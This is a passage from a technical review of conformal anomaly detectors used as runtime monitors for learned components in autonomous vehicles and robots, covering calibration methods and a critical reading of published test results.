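This calculation covers one value of ε, fixed in advance. A martingale uses p-values of every size, so it needs a correction that holds for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide one, and the package nonconform, by Hennhöfer and colleagues, includes this calibration-conditional correction. The user sets δ, the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set for which the limit fails. In a demonstration with δ = 0.1, the correction lowered the share of false alarms among all alarms in the worst trials, but the detector caught fewer anomalies.

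### Getting more scores from scarce data

Holding data back for calibration is a problem when there are few normal drives. If a fleet has recorded 200 and the engineer trains on half and calibrates on the other half, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101.

Cross-conformal methods use every drive for both training and calibration. The engineer divides the 200 drives into ten groups and trains ten networks, each on nine of the groups. Each network then scores the group left out of its training. This gives 200 calibration scores, and the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/201. The jackknife leaves out one drive at a time, which requires training 200 networks. A bootstrap version trains each network on a random sample of the drives, drawn with replacement, and scores the drives that the sample left out.

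The extra computation continues on the road. In nonconform's "plus" mode, the monitor keeps all ten networks, runs each new frame through all of them and combines the scores. Deep SVDD took 2.2 ms per frame in the braking system, so ten networks would take about 22 ms, within the 50 ms available. Ten VAEs at 37 ms each would take about 370 ms, which is too long. A faster mode keeps a single network but relies on the assumption that leaving out a few drives hardly changes its scores. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that none of these methods has a guarantee quite as exact as that of a simple split.

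The package can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and compute p-values from it. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but one far below 1/(n + 1) relies on a guess about scores higher than any in the sample. According to the package's documentation, this method isn't conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Splitting by frame or by drive

Cai and Koutsoukos randomly assigned about 80% of the steering images to the training set. When the images are successive video frames, a random split puts near-copies in both the training and calibration sets, because a car travelling at 97 km/h moves only 1.3 m between frames at 20 frames a second. The frames immediately before and after a calibration frame each have an 80% chance of being in the training set, so about 96% of calibration frames have at least one immediate neighbour there.

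Calibrating on leaked frames has much the same effect as calibrating on the training set, and too many normal frames from a new drive rank as strange. Suppose scores on a new drive follow a bell curve with mean 12 and standard deviation 2, while the leaked calibration frames average 10 with the same spread. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal frames is then 14.7, and 9% of the frames on the new drive exceed it.

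A random split can also hide this fault in testing. If the test frames come from the same shuffled data, they too have near-copies in the training set, so the measured false-alarm rate matches ε and the excess false alarms appear only on the road. An engineer can measure the excess by calibrating both ways and counting alarms on drives left out of both splits.

The remedy is to split the data by whole drives. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that estimates from camera images whether a vehicle is keeping to its safety rules. It divides the recorded episodes into training, calibration and test sets, and its guarantee requires only that the episodes be exchangeable.

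Even whole drives can be nearly identical, because two trips along the same street on the same afternoon share the light, the parked cars and the dirt on the lens. The split should be by day if the monitor must work on new days, and by vehicle if it will go into new vehicles.

Frames within a drive remain dependent even when the data are split by drive, but the Beta formula assumes independent frames. Suppose 2,040 calibration frames come from 20 drives of 102 frames each, and whether one frame exceeds the threshold has a correlation of 0.5 with whether another frame from the same drive does. The usual formula for clustered samples divides 2,040 by 1 + 101 × 0.5, leaving the equivalent of about 40 independent frames. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate at ε = 0.05 is then about 3.4 percentage points instead of 0.5. Recording the same 20 drives at a higher frame rate would add almost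 no information.

The mix of conditions in the calibration drives also matters. If a tenth of the drives took place at night and only night drives score above the threshold, an overall false alarm rate of 5% means false alarms on half of night drives. The bound still holds because it covers only the average over the mix. Separate thresholds for day and night would fix this, but each needs its own calibration drives.

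### One score per drive

A false-alarm rate per frame is little help to an operator who wants to know how many trips the monitor will interrupt. Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds at one random moment of an episode from one that holds at every moment. For example, a seven-second braking run has 140 frames, so a monitor that flags 5% of normal frames raises an average of seven alarms per run. How many runs it interrupts depends on whether those alarms bunch together. If the frames were independent, nearly every run would have at least one alarm.

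The engineer can avoid modeling that dependence by reducing each calibration drive to its highest score. The conformal test then ranks drives instead of frames. If the threshold is the m-th highest of these maxima, the probability that an exchangeable new drive ever exceeds it is at most ε. This bound holds however the frames within a drive depend on one another. The score can be a frame's strangeness, a martingale or a running sum.

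Using only the maximum from each run makes n much smaller. The 108 normal braking runs would supply only 108 maxima, so the lowest false-alarm rate per run they could support is 1/109, or about 0.9%.

Researchers who build failure detectors for robot arms have adopted this kind of calibration. One detector in Agia's (2026) *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* monitors a robot that repeatedly plans short sequences of movements. Successive plans overlap in time, and the detector adds up how much they differ in the overlaps over the whole run. These differences can't be negative, so the total never falls and its final value is its maximum. Laxhammar and Falkman's ship detector relies on the same property. The threshold for the robot detector is the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs.

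In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, Agia calibrated a failure detector on 50 successful runs. The detector caught 99% of failures and raised alarms on 6% of successful runs under familiar conditions, close to the intended 5%. On a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, the calibration set had only ten runs. The detector caught eight failures in ten and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten calibration runs can't support a guarantee of a 5% false alarm rate, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 9.1%.

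Agia adds a second detector, a vision-language model that watches a video of the run, and stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm. Together they caught all ten real failures, still with only one false alarm. But in the worst case the false-alarm rates of two detectors add up, so a vehicle with several monitors should either divide its allowed false-alarm rate among them or calibrate the combined alarm. A running total also suits a robot task with a time limit better than an open-ended drive, because small disagreements would eventually add up to an alarm on a long enough normal drive.

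Very small calibration sets can make results look inconsistent. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that a technician controls remotely to handle cables in a data centre. Their world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from recent images and movements, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They use the average uncertainty as the score, smooth it over 50 time steps and keep the maximum for each run.

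Ward and colleagues trained the model on 83 normal runs and kept 14 more for calibration and testing. They split these 14 in half at random 32 times, each time setting the threshold on seven runs with ε = 0.15 and testing on the other seven and on nine failures. On average the monitor recognised 95.1% of the failures and passed 87.9% of the normal runs, but the pass rate had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. They suspect that the small number of runs is why the pass rate does not always match the intended 85%.

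Chance in the choice of calibration runs is enough to produce the reported spread. With seven calibration runs and ε = 0.15, the corrected threshold is the highest of the seven maxima. If all 14 runs are exchangeable, the share of the other seven that stays below this threshold averages 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Ward and colleagues also warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave would break exchangeability in longer use.

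### Thresholds that change during the run

A single threshold has to be higher than the highest score in a normal run. If normal scores are low at the start and high in the middle, a serious fault at the start can score below the threshold and be missed. A functional conformal band uses a threshold that varies over time instead.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use such a band for robots that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their detector is a small network that trains on both successful and failed runs and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. They calibrate the threshold on successful runs alone:

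1. Repeat the last score of each calibration run until all runs have the same length, then put 30% of the runs in group A and 70% in group B.
2. From group A, compute the average score μ(t) at each time t, and a width σ(t), the largest distance from that average at time t after leaving out outlying runs.
3. For each run in group B, find the largest value of (s(t) − μ(t))/σ(t) over the whole run, where s(t) is its score.
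4. Let h be the (1 − ε) quantile of these maxima. Raise an alarm as soon as a new run's score reaches μ(t) + hσ(t).

The third step reduces each run to one number, so the false-alarm rate is again per run. Group A sets only the shape of the band. A badly chosen shape makes the detector less sensitive but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, as long as h includes the usual finite-sample correction.

Park and colleagues compared the band with simpler thresholds using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. For one robot model, π0, the band reached 0.89 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 for a single conformal threshold and 0.71 for a fixed threshold of 0.5. For another, OpenVLA, the band and the single conformal threshold both reached 0.83. The benefit therefore depends on how much normal scores vary over a run. These figures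 are averages over values of ε from 0.15 to 0.25, and balanced accuracy combines false alarms with misses, so they cannot be used to check whether the false-alarm rate matched ε. Park and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability holds only approximately on new tasks, because all the calibration runs come from other tasks.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) uses a simpler band, the average normal score plus a constant. Its better detector tracks the objects on a table, compares their paths with those in successful demonstrations, and checks whether the objects move together as they should. Half of the demonstrations serve as the reference and the other half as the calibration set. The calibration set is split again into runs for computing the average and runs for setting the constant.

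Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen level is only indicative, because they compute the offset from a few tens of runs and take the plain quantile without the finite-sample correction. Their detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps at ε = 0.05, and between 10% and 15% at ε = 0.99. ε limits the share of runs with at least one alarm, not the share of time steps, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ε, though they read the difference as a mismatch. A normal run that crosses the band for one step in 600 counts as a false alarm but adds almost nothing to the share of flagged steps. They also set the offset from deviations in both directions but alarm only on high scores, which lowers the rate further.

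Their main results are averages over values of ε from 0.80 to 0.95. A vehicle could not use these settings because they allow an alarm at some point in most normal runs. The main detector did best at much stricter settings, between 0.05 and 0.15, so its usefulness does not depend on the looser ones.

A band indexed by time needs each moment to correspond to a similar situation in every run. The braking simulation meets this requirement because each run starts about 100 m from a stopped car. On an ordinary trip, the car may be on a motorway in the third minute one day and in a car park the next. A shuttle on a fixed route could index the band by its position along the route instead. Runs that last longer than the calibration runs are also a problem. Rolland and colleagues hold the band at its last value for the extra time, although no calibration data cover it.

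### Three ways to set the final threshold

The simplest choice is to state a false-alarm rate ε and let the ranking of calibration scores set the threshold. This works for a conformal p-value but not for a martingale computed from successive frames, which has no proven false-alarm rate.

The second option is to compute the combined score on complete normal runs and set the threshold at a high quantile of the runs' maximum scores, as the robot detectors do. This guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate per run, but not on the number of missed failures. Agia points out that a guarantee on detection would need failed runs as well as successful ones.

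One way to set the threshold is to test candidate values on both normal and OOD episodes and pick the one that best balances false alarms, misses and delay. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds for their car experiments this way. Some work on underwater vehicles uses a related method that weighs the remaining risk against the share of inputs the monitor accepts.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* gives some idea of how much searching for a threshold on labelled failures can help. Rolland and colleagues score their detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect alarms and about 0 for random ones. Their main detector scored 0.75 and 0.72 on the two datasets with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 when thresholds were set from normal runs alone. Their second detector, which predicts where the objects will move next, dropped further on the first dataset,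 from 0.49 to 0.35. The hindsight scores are upper limits because the search used the same runs that produced them.

A search fits the threshold to the anomalies it was given, so a value tuned on heavy rain may be too high for a smeared lens that raises the score only slightly. The false-alarm count from the search is also too optimistic if the engineer tried many thresholds on the same normal runs. Even with a fixed threshold, a monitor that raises no false alarms in 50 new normal runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 5.8% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

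The two approaches can be combined well. The engineer can use OOD episodes to choose the strangeness score, the window length and the allowance in the running sum, then freeze these choices and set the final threshold on fresh normal runs. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because those runs weren't used to make the earlier choices. It would be lost only if the engineer then adjusted the threshold to catch another anomaly.

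### Adapting to drift

Normal data change as the seasons pass and the camera ages, so a fixed calibration set slowly goes out of date. If the engineer knows how the mix of conditions has changed, weighting can correct for it. Suppose 10% of the calibration drives were at night, but the fleet now drives at night half the time. Each night score then gets a weight of 5 and each day score a weight of 5/9, and the p-value uses weighted counts. As Hennhöfer and colleagues point out, weighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the calibration drives, such as snow. The result is also unstable when a few scores have large weights.

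Adaptive conformal methods, which Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, trace to work by Gibbs and Candès from 2021, need no such knowledge. Instead of correcting the calibration set, they move the level at which the test operates. Let εₜ be the level in force at step t, and let aₜ be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

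εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − aₜ)

where γ is a small step size. Each alarm lowers the level and makes the next alarm less likely. Each quiet step raises it slightly. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(a₁ + … + a_T)/T − ε = (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/(γT)

The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the monitor never alarms and above 1 it always does. The right-hand side is therefore at most (1 + γ)/(γT) in absolute value, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. With γ = 0.005 and 20 frames a second, the share of frames with an alarm is within 0.3 percentage points of ε after an hour. This result holds without any assumption about the inputs, including exchangeability.

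That generality is dangerous in a monitor. Suppose ε is 0.01, the calibration set has 2,040 scores, and the vehicle enters thick fog in which every frame ranks as stranger than all of them. Every p-value is then 1/2,041. The first two foggy frames raise alarms, and each alarm lowers the level by 0.00495, so the level falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The third frame passes because its p-value is now above the level. For the rest of the fog, the monitor raises an alarm about once every hundred frames, as it does on a clear road, because the guarantee fixes the long-run alarm rate at 1% regardless of the input.

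The update makes more sense for a network that predicts a quantity with an interval around it than for a monitor. If the true value keeps falling outside the interval, the update widens the interval, which still warns the user that the prediction is uncertain. But a monitor that adapts in the same way stops raising alarms.

Martinez Gil and colleagues adapt the comparison set instead of the level, for industrial sensor signals. They give each past score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. With W as the sum of the weights, the probability of a false alarm is at most

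ε + Σ wᵢdᵢ/(W + 1)

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new score and the i-th past score trade places. It is zero for exchangeable scores, which brings back the ordinary bound. Old scores from different conditions have a large dᵢ and should get little weight. But the smallest possible p-value is 1/(W + 1), so discarding too much of the past leaves the test unable to raise an alarm at a strict level.

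A common scheme lets the weights decay with age. If each weight is 0.99 times the next, the total weight W approaches 100. After five seconds of fog at 20 frames a second, foggy frames hold 63% of that total, so further fog looks normal. Martinez Gil and colleagues instead learn weights that make past p-values evenly spread, which favours earlier stretches of the signal with similar errors. They also assume that the history is ideally free of anomalies. If up to 5% of it may be anomalous, they would raise a p-value of 0.01 to 0.06.

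A vehicle can avoid learning to treat an anomaly as normal by updating its calibration set only between drives, and only from drives that a person has confirmed as normal. Keeping the original calibration set and testing new data against both sets also helps. If the old set produces alarms that the new set doesn't, conditions have changed, and someone can decide whether the network that steers the car has been tested under the new conditions.

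The nonconform package covers much of this work, including splits, cross-conformal scores, corrected p-values and weights. In version 1.0.2, engineers can calibrate an already trained network only with the simple split. Several popular anomaly detectors are also unsuitable for this version because the proof requires a scoring function that stays fixed after training, and theirs doesn't. Engineers must still group the data because the package doesn't detect whether the frames came from 1,000 drives or from one.

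### A worked calibration for four shuttles

Suppose a company runs four shuttles on a fixed route. Each makes ten runs a day, and the company will accept a false alarm on at most 1% of normal runs. It has recorded 25 days of normal service, or 1,000 runs, plus 20 runs in fog. The monitor uses a VAE with ten reconstructions per frame and a running sum, as in the braking system. The engineers divide the normal runs by whole days:

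| Days | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | Train the VAE |
| 2 | 80 | Supply the stored frame scores and, with the 20 foggy runs, choose the allowance |
| 10 | 400 | Set the alarm threshold |
| 3 (the most recent) | 120 | Test the finished monitor |

The search on the second group gives an allowance of 6, and the engineers freeze the monitor. They then play the 400 calibration runs through it and record the highest value the running sum reaches in each. The five highest are 171, 148, 133, 126 and 119.

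With n = 400 and ε = 0.01, ε(n + 1) is 4.01, so m is 4 and the threshold is 126. The expected false-alarm rate is 4/401, or just under 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The true rate has a 10% chance of being above about 1.7%.

The company wants more certainty than that. If the threshold is the second-highest value, 148, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 9%. The expected rate falls to 0.5%, or one false alarm every five working days across the fleet. The higher threshold makes the alarm somewhat slower. If conditions are strange enough to give every reconstruction a p-value of 0.01, the alarm comes after 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5. If the p-values are all 0.05, it comes after about 4.5 seconds instead of 3.8.

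Before accepting the threshold, the engineers check which days the highest values came from. If three of the top four came from one hazy morning, the 400 runs carry less information than the calculation assumes, and the company should record runs on more days rather than more runs per day.

The engineers finish by testing the monitor on the three most recent days. At a threshold of 148, they should expect 0.6 false alarms in 120 runs. Four or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and would suggest that the recent days differ from the calibration days. The engineers should then check the flagged runs for a cause, such as a new camera setting or roadworks on the route, before changing the threshold. If they simply raised it until the alarms stopped, the cause would remain and they would need new data to test the new threshold.

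## How well have these detectors worked on autonomous cars?

In tests published between 2020 and 2024, conformal monitors caught nearly every large change in a car's surroundings and raised few false alarms. Most of the tests were short runs in a simulator, and researchers often tuned the alarm settings on the same runs they reported. The monitored networks were small by the standards of 2026. The distance network in the braking system has five convolutional layers, and none of these studies monitors a large driving model such as AutoVLA.

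### Emergency braking in simulated rain

Several later studies reuse the braking experiment that Cai and Koutsoukos published in 2020 and extended in 2022. They simulated 200 runs, each starting with a rain setting between 0 and 10. The setting began to rise after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, by a fixed 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, and levelled off after 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. It stayed within the training range, which ends at 20, in 108 runs and passed 20 in the other 92. Every frame from then on counted as OOD. Each run ended at the first alarm.

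In the extended study, Cai and Koutsoukos tried 24 settings in their main comparison and 12 more in a search for settings with no false alarms. The table shows a selection.

| Detector | Draws or window (N) | Threshold | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 rainy runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) |
| VAE | 20 | 250 | 2 | 0 | 17.6 frames (0.88 s) |
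| VAE with saliency map | 10 | 156 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 frames (1.17 s) |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 18.1 frames (0.91 s) |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

With each of the 24 main settings, the detectors detected every rainy run and raised at most two false alarms. The average delays ranged from 12 to 24 frames. Delays for the VAE with saliency maps were 21 to 24 frames, although the paper describes the delay as under 20 frames, or one second, for all the methods. In the search for settings with no false alarms, the detectors missed up to two of the 92 rainy runs.

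The usable range of thresholds was narrow. With a ten-frame window, log M can reach about 44, but deep SVDD raised a false alarm at a threshold of 12 and missed a rainy run at 15.

The delays depend heavily on how gradually the rain increased. The rain setting, which runs to 100, rises by at most 9 points during the average delay of 18 frames, so the alarm came on average at a setting below 30. A sudden downpour would probably trigger the alarm sooner.

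If the alarm comes after an average delay, the car seems to have enough time to stop. In the normal run from the 2020 paper, the car slowed almost steadily from 97 km/h to a standstill in seven seconds. If it slowed the same way, the rain level passed 20 after two seconds, and the alarm sounded 0.9 seconds later, the car would be moving at about 57 km/h with 36 m left. Hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 16 m. But a car that has misjudged the distance may be going faster, and the published averages don't show how late the slowest alarms came. Each run ended at the alarm, so the experiment did not test whether any response would have prevented the collision.

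Most of the 2022 paper's figures for the plain VAE and deep SVDD detectors match the 2020 figures to two decimal places, so both papers evidently report the same 200 runs. The 2022 paper therefore does not independently confirm the 2020 results.

### What 108 runs can establish

For the settings with no false alarms in 108 runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per run, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For the settings with two false alarms, the limit is 5.7%. The detectors caught all 92 rainy runs, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.2%.

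These rates are for runs of about seven seconds. The 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes, and although none raised an alarm, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 false alarms an hour. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one an hour, the researchers would need three hours of driving without an alarm, or about 1,540 runs.

Even these limits are too favourable, because they are valid only if the detector was fixed before the runs began. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for parameters that gave a short delay and few false alarms, and they don't describe testing the result on separate runs. If a search set the threshold just above the highest value reached in 108 normal runs, those runs would produce no false alarms, but a new normal run would still have about a 1 in 109 chance of exceeding the threshold. At seven seconds a run, that is almost five false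 alarms an hour.

The saliency-map detectors provide a modest check on the parameter search. In the main comparison, they used the parameters chosen for the plain detectors and still raised at most two false alarms and missed nothing. The parameters therefore still work after some change in the score, although this comparison again used the same 200 runs.

The normal runs also vary little. In each one, a car approaches one stopped vehicle under similar conditions. A single speed-limit sign raised the VAE's score, and an hour of city driving would include hundreds of such details.

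### Lines painted on the road

Besides rain, Cai and Koutsoukos tested a deliberate attack. CARLA comes with a network that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted on the road could make this network follow a path the attacker chose. Cai and Koutsoukos tested the attack on right-hand corners, where it works best, and varied the position and angle of the lines.

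The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacked runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. If their true miss rate were above 2.8%, the chance of no misses in 105 runs would be less than 5%.

However, the paper gives no count of false alarms in runs without painted lines. It plots one attacked run, and the extended version adds one normal run in which the martingale stayed low. A detector that sounded an alarm in every run would also score 105 out of 105, so the detection figure means little without a false-alarm rate.

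Another concern is that the detectors learned from far less data than the driving network. The network learned from 14 hours of human driving, while the detectors learned from 506 images, or about 51 seconds at the simulator's ten frames a second. Those images covered clear and cloudy weather at noon, with the car turning left, turning right or going straight. The network's training data might include sunsets or wet streets that are missing from the detectors' images. An alarm in this experiment therefore means only that an image is unlike those 506, not that it is unlike the driving network's own training data.

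In 2024 Yang and colleagues reran the attack with their prototype detector and with the VAE detector. Both detected the attack in all 105 attacked runs and raised the alarm before every crash. The prototype detector gave an average warning of 60 frames, or six seconds, compared with 21 frames for the VAE. But the researchers had set the prototype detector to raise alarms more readily for this test. In one of the two versions they report, ε was 0.07, which permits false alarms on up to 7% of normal windows, and the comparison again leaves out attack-free runs. Some of the extra warning time may come from the change in settings.

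### Recordings from real drives

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detectors on real images from Ford's seasonal dataset, which self-driving test cars recorded in different weather and traffic. They trained a network to estimate changes in the car's heading from camera images taken seven times a second. The training set had 3,556 images and the calibration set had 889, all from one drive in cloudy weather along a freeway, an overpass and a bridge. On test images like these, the network was off by 0.016 degrees on average.

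The evaluation used 50 normal and 50 OOD episodes of 20 seconds each. The OOD episodes came from a drive through a residential area in sunshine. No setting raised a false alarm or missed more than one OOD episode. The average delays ranged from 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at seven frames a second. These delays were shorter than in the braking test when counted in frames, but that doesn't mean detection was faster.

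With 50 episodes of each kind, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% per episode. For a setting with one miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 9.1%. The 50 normal episodes last less than 17 minutes in total.

The test was easy because both the weather and the type of road changed, from a cloudy freeway to a sunny residential street. The experiment therefore can't show which change triggered the alarms. It also lacks the most informative comparison, a second cloudy drive on a freeway. If the detectors raised an alarm there too, they would be reacting to any drive other than the one they had learned.

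The paper also does not say which drive the normal episodes came from. Together they contain 7,000 frames, more than the 4,445 images used for training and calibration. If they overlap with the training drive, the detectors were partly tested on images they were trained on, or on near-copies of them.

The thresholds give some reason to suspect this. One deep SVDD setting used a ten-frame window and a threshold of only 4. If the p-values were independent, about one normal window in 2,000 would exceed that threshold, or about three of the windows in these episodes. Neighbouring frames are very similar, which should increase the number, as it apparently did in the braking runs, yet the detector raised no false alarms. This could be due to chance, or the normal episodes could have been unusually familiar.

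These thresholds transfer poorly from one car to another. In the braking system, deep SVDD with a ten-frame window needed a threshold of about 14 to avoid false alarms. On the Ford recordings, a threshold of 6 missed one of the 50 OOD episodes, so a threshold of 14 would have missed at least that one.

Ramakrishna and colleagues ran a smaller test on nuImages, which has two photographs for each second of driving. Their β-VAE detector was trained on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, and a scene counted as OOD if one of the two was missing. The detector flagged 65 of 70 OOD images and none of 30 normal ones. It missed the first five OOD images, before enough evidence had built up. Each group of images came from a single scene, so each result covers only one street on one occasion. The detector's window held 30 images, so the normal scene filled it only once.

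Kaur and colleagues tested CODiT on skids using 72 real clips of cars driving straight (24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing) and 100 clips of skids. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, meaning that it ranked a skid as stranger than normal driving about nine times in ten. That is useful, but well short of the accuracy needed for a car alarm that checks a new window with every frame.

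### Laser scans from a model racing car

Yang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a one-tenth-scale racing car, which are the closest these studies come to a real vehicle failing under the control of a learned component. The car was steered by a neural network that takes laser scans as input and was trained in a simulator, where the car never crashed. On a real L-shaped track, reflective walls deflected some of the laser beams, so the scans showed open space where there was a wall, and the car sometimes drove into it.

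The detectors learned from 8 simulated runs and used 10 more for calibration. The test set had 236 runs, of which 55 ended in a crash. No one had labelled the faulty scans, so the researchers counted an alarm as correct if a crash followed.

With a 20-scan window, the prototype detector raised an alarm before 75% of the crashes, an average of 14 scans ahead. About 18% of its alarms came in runs without a crash. The VAE detector raised an alarm before 86% of the crashes, but 77% of its alarms came in runs without one. These percentages imply that the VAE detector raised alarms in roughly 220 of the 236 runs, compared with fewer than 60 for the prototype detector.

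An alarm without a crash was not necessarily a mistake, because the detectors were trained only on simulated scans, and all real scans may differ somewhat from those. But a monitor that raises an alarm in more than nine out of ten runs is almost useless for deciding when the car should stop. When the researchers tried several settings on the same runs, a stricter setting reduced both the unnecessary alarms and the share of crashes detected.

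### Unfamiliar distances, vehicles and classes

Weather changes the whole image, so it is easier to detect than other changes with a score that adds up errors across the image. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested three kinds of change on the braking system, using a VAE that also estimates the distance. They used 15,920 training images and 3,980 calibration images, about twice as many as in the original experiment.

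The detector again handled heavy rain well, catching all 50 rainy runs and raising no false alarms in 50 normal ones. But the rain settings ranged from 30 to 100, so the test left out the borderline values between 20 and 30, where most of the alarms in the original experiment occurred. The detector also caught every run in which the car ahead was twice the normal size.

The results were much worse when the training data contained no distances between 15 and 45 m. The detector missed 11 to 14 of 50 runs (22% to 28%), depending on the number of reconstructions. A car at 30 m looks like something between a car at 10 m and a car at 50 m, so a VAE may be able to reconstruct it without training on that distance. The distance network did not handle the missing distances as well, and its errors were large.

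Weighting the pixels reduced the misses to two or three but caused three or four false alarms in the 50 normal runs of the rain test. Even three false alarms in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 15%. The missing distances have no matching false-alarm count because every run passed through them, so none was normal. Despite the misses, Cai and colleagues describe the errors in this test as very few.

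A new kind of obstacle was easier to detect. Yang and colleagues simulated 27 runs with a bicycle in place of the car ahead, and both the prototype and the VAE detector flagged all of them, usually within a frame. The bicycle was the only vehicle in front and was there for the whole run. A cyclist appearing at the edge of a busy street would change far fewer pixels.

The adversarial autoencoder has no driving results to compare with these. Its only test on a physical machine used vibrations from a gearbox. Cai and colleagues trained it on data recorded under light load and checked whether it flagged data from heavier loads. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.67 to 0.69, although the same network identified the gearbox's faults with 96% accuracy on data similar to its training data.

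### Different results for the same detector

Comparisons between detectors are less reliable than their precise figures make them seem. In 2023, Kaur and colleagues published CODiT and compared it with Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector in fog, snow and darkness. Yang and colleagues tested the same VAE detector in 2024. The two studies share several authors, and both used 27 CARLA runs for each condition. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

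| Condition | VAE detector in the CODiT study | CODiT | VAE detector in the prototype study | Prototype detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.52 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Night | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The VAE detector did no better than chance in one study and was nearly perfect in the other. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Kaur and colleagues judged every 16-frame window separately, while Yang and colleagues judged whole runs and counted a run as detected after a single alarm. A detector that responds strongly for only a few frames in each foggy run can score badly on the first measure and well on the second. Differences in training may also have mattered. A large reported advantage over the VAE detector may reflect a weak implementation of it.

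The ranking also depends on which detectors are compared. In the CODiT study, a β-VAE detector scored 0.975 in snow, slightly better than CODiT, but 0.41 in fog, which is worse than chance. A 2021 detector by Feng and colleagues, which also examines several frames together, scored 0.96 in snow but only 0.75 at night. CODiT was the only one of the four detectors that did well in all three conditions.

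Kaur and colleagues made the foggy, snowy and dark drives by editing the 27 normal test drives with image software. Each altered drive shows the same road and traffic as its original and differs only in weather or lighting. The Ford test lacked this control. However, artificial fog may contain patterns that real fog does not, and a detector could be responding to those patterns.

The area under the curve also does not measure whether a particular threshold works. Yang and colleagues tested a β-VAE detector by Sundar and colleagues, which is different from Ramakrishna's. Its area under the curve in snow was 0.99, so its scores separated snowy runs from normal ones almost perfectly. But it missed all 27 snowy runs because the threshold chosen on validation data was too high.

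Yang and colleagues also repeated the rain test, with 26 normal runs and 74 rainy ones. The prototype detector made no errors. The VAE detector caught every rainy run but raised false alarms in two normal runs, and Sundar's detector missed all 74 rainy runs. The difference between the prototype and VAE detectors could easily be due to chance, because with only 26 normal runs, zero false alarms is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 11%, and two with a rate of up to 22%.

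Both of those detectors had an average delay of zero in the rain test, compared with about 18 frames in the original experiment. The test's design probably explains the improvement. The training runs had rain settings from 0 to 10, but a frame counted as OOD only above 20, so the alarm was presumably already sounding when the increasing rain crossed that limit. In the original experiment, the training range went right up to the limit.

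Regardless of the comparison, the prototype detector had the advantage that the researchers did not have to search rainy runs for its threshold. The threshold comes from a chosen false-alarm rate, ε = 0.01 per window, and a rule for combining p-values that is meant to allow for dependence between frames. If the normal test runs were about as long as the training runs, they contained about 3,000 windows, and the bound would have allowed about 30 false alarms. In a separate check with ten random splits of the data, the average false-alarm rate on normal windows stayed below ε for values from 0.01 to 0.2. However, a rate of 1% per window is still far too high for everyday driving.

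### Handing control to another driver

In most of these experiments, an alarm has no effect on the car. In 2021, Ramakrishna and colleagues connected their β-VAE detector to the steering of a simulated car. A neural network normally steered the car from camera images. When the detector raised an alarm, a simple switch gave control to the built-in autopilot of the CARLA simulator.

In an earlier demonstration without the detector, the network steered the car accurately in familiar scenes but into a side wall when the rain setting rose to 60, above the training limit of 50. With the detector running, the network briefly steered wrong when conditions changed, and then the autopilot took over.

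The test had five scenes. One was normal, and in the other four the rain, the brightness, both, or the road changed after two seconds. The detector took an average of 12.6 frames, or about a second, to raise the alarm. That was about as quick as deep SVDD, which took 11 frames, and an ordinary VAE, which took 13.

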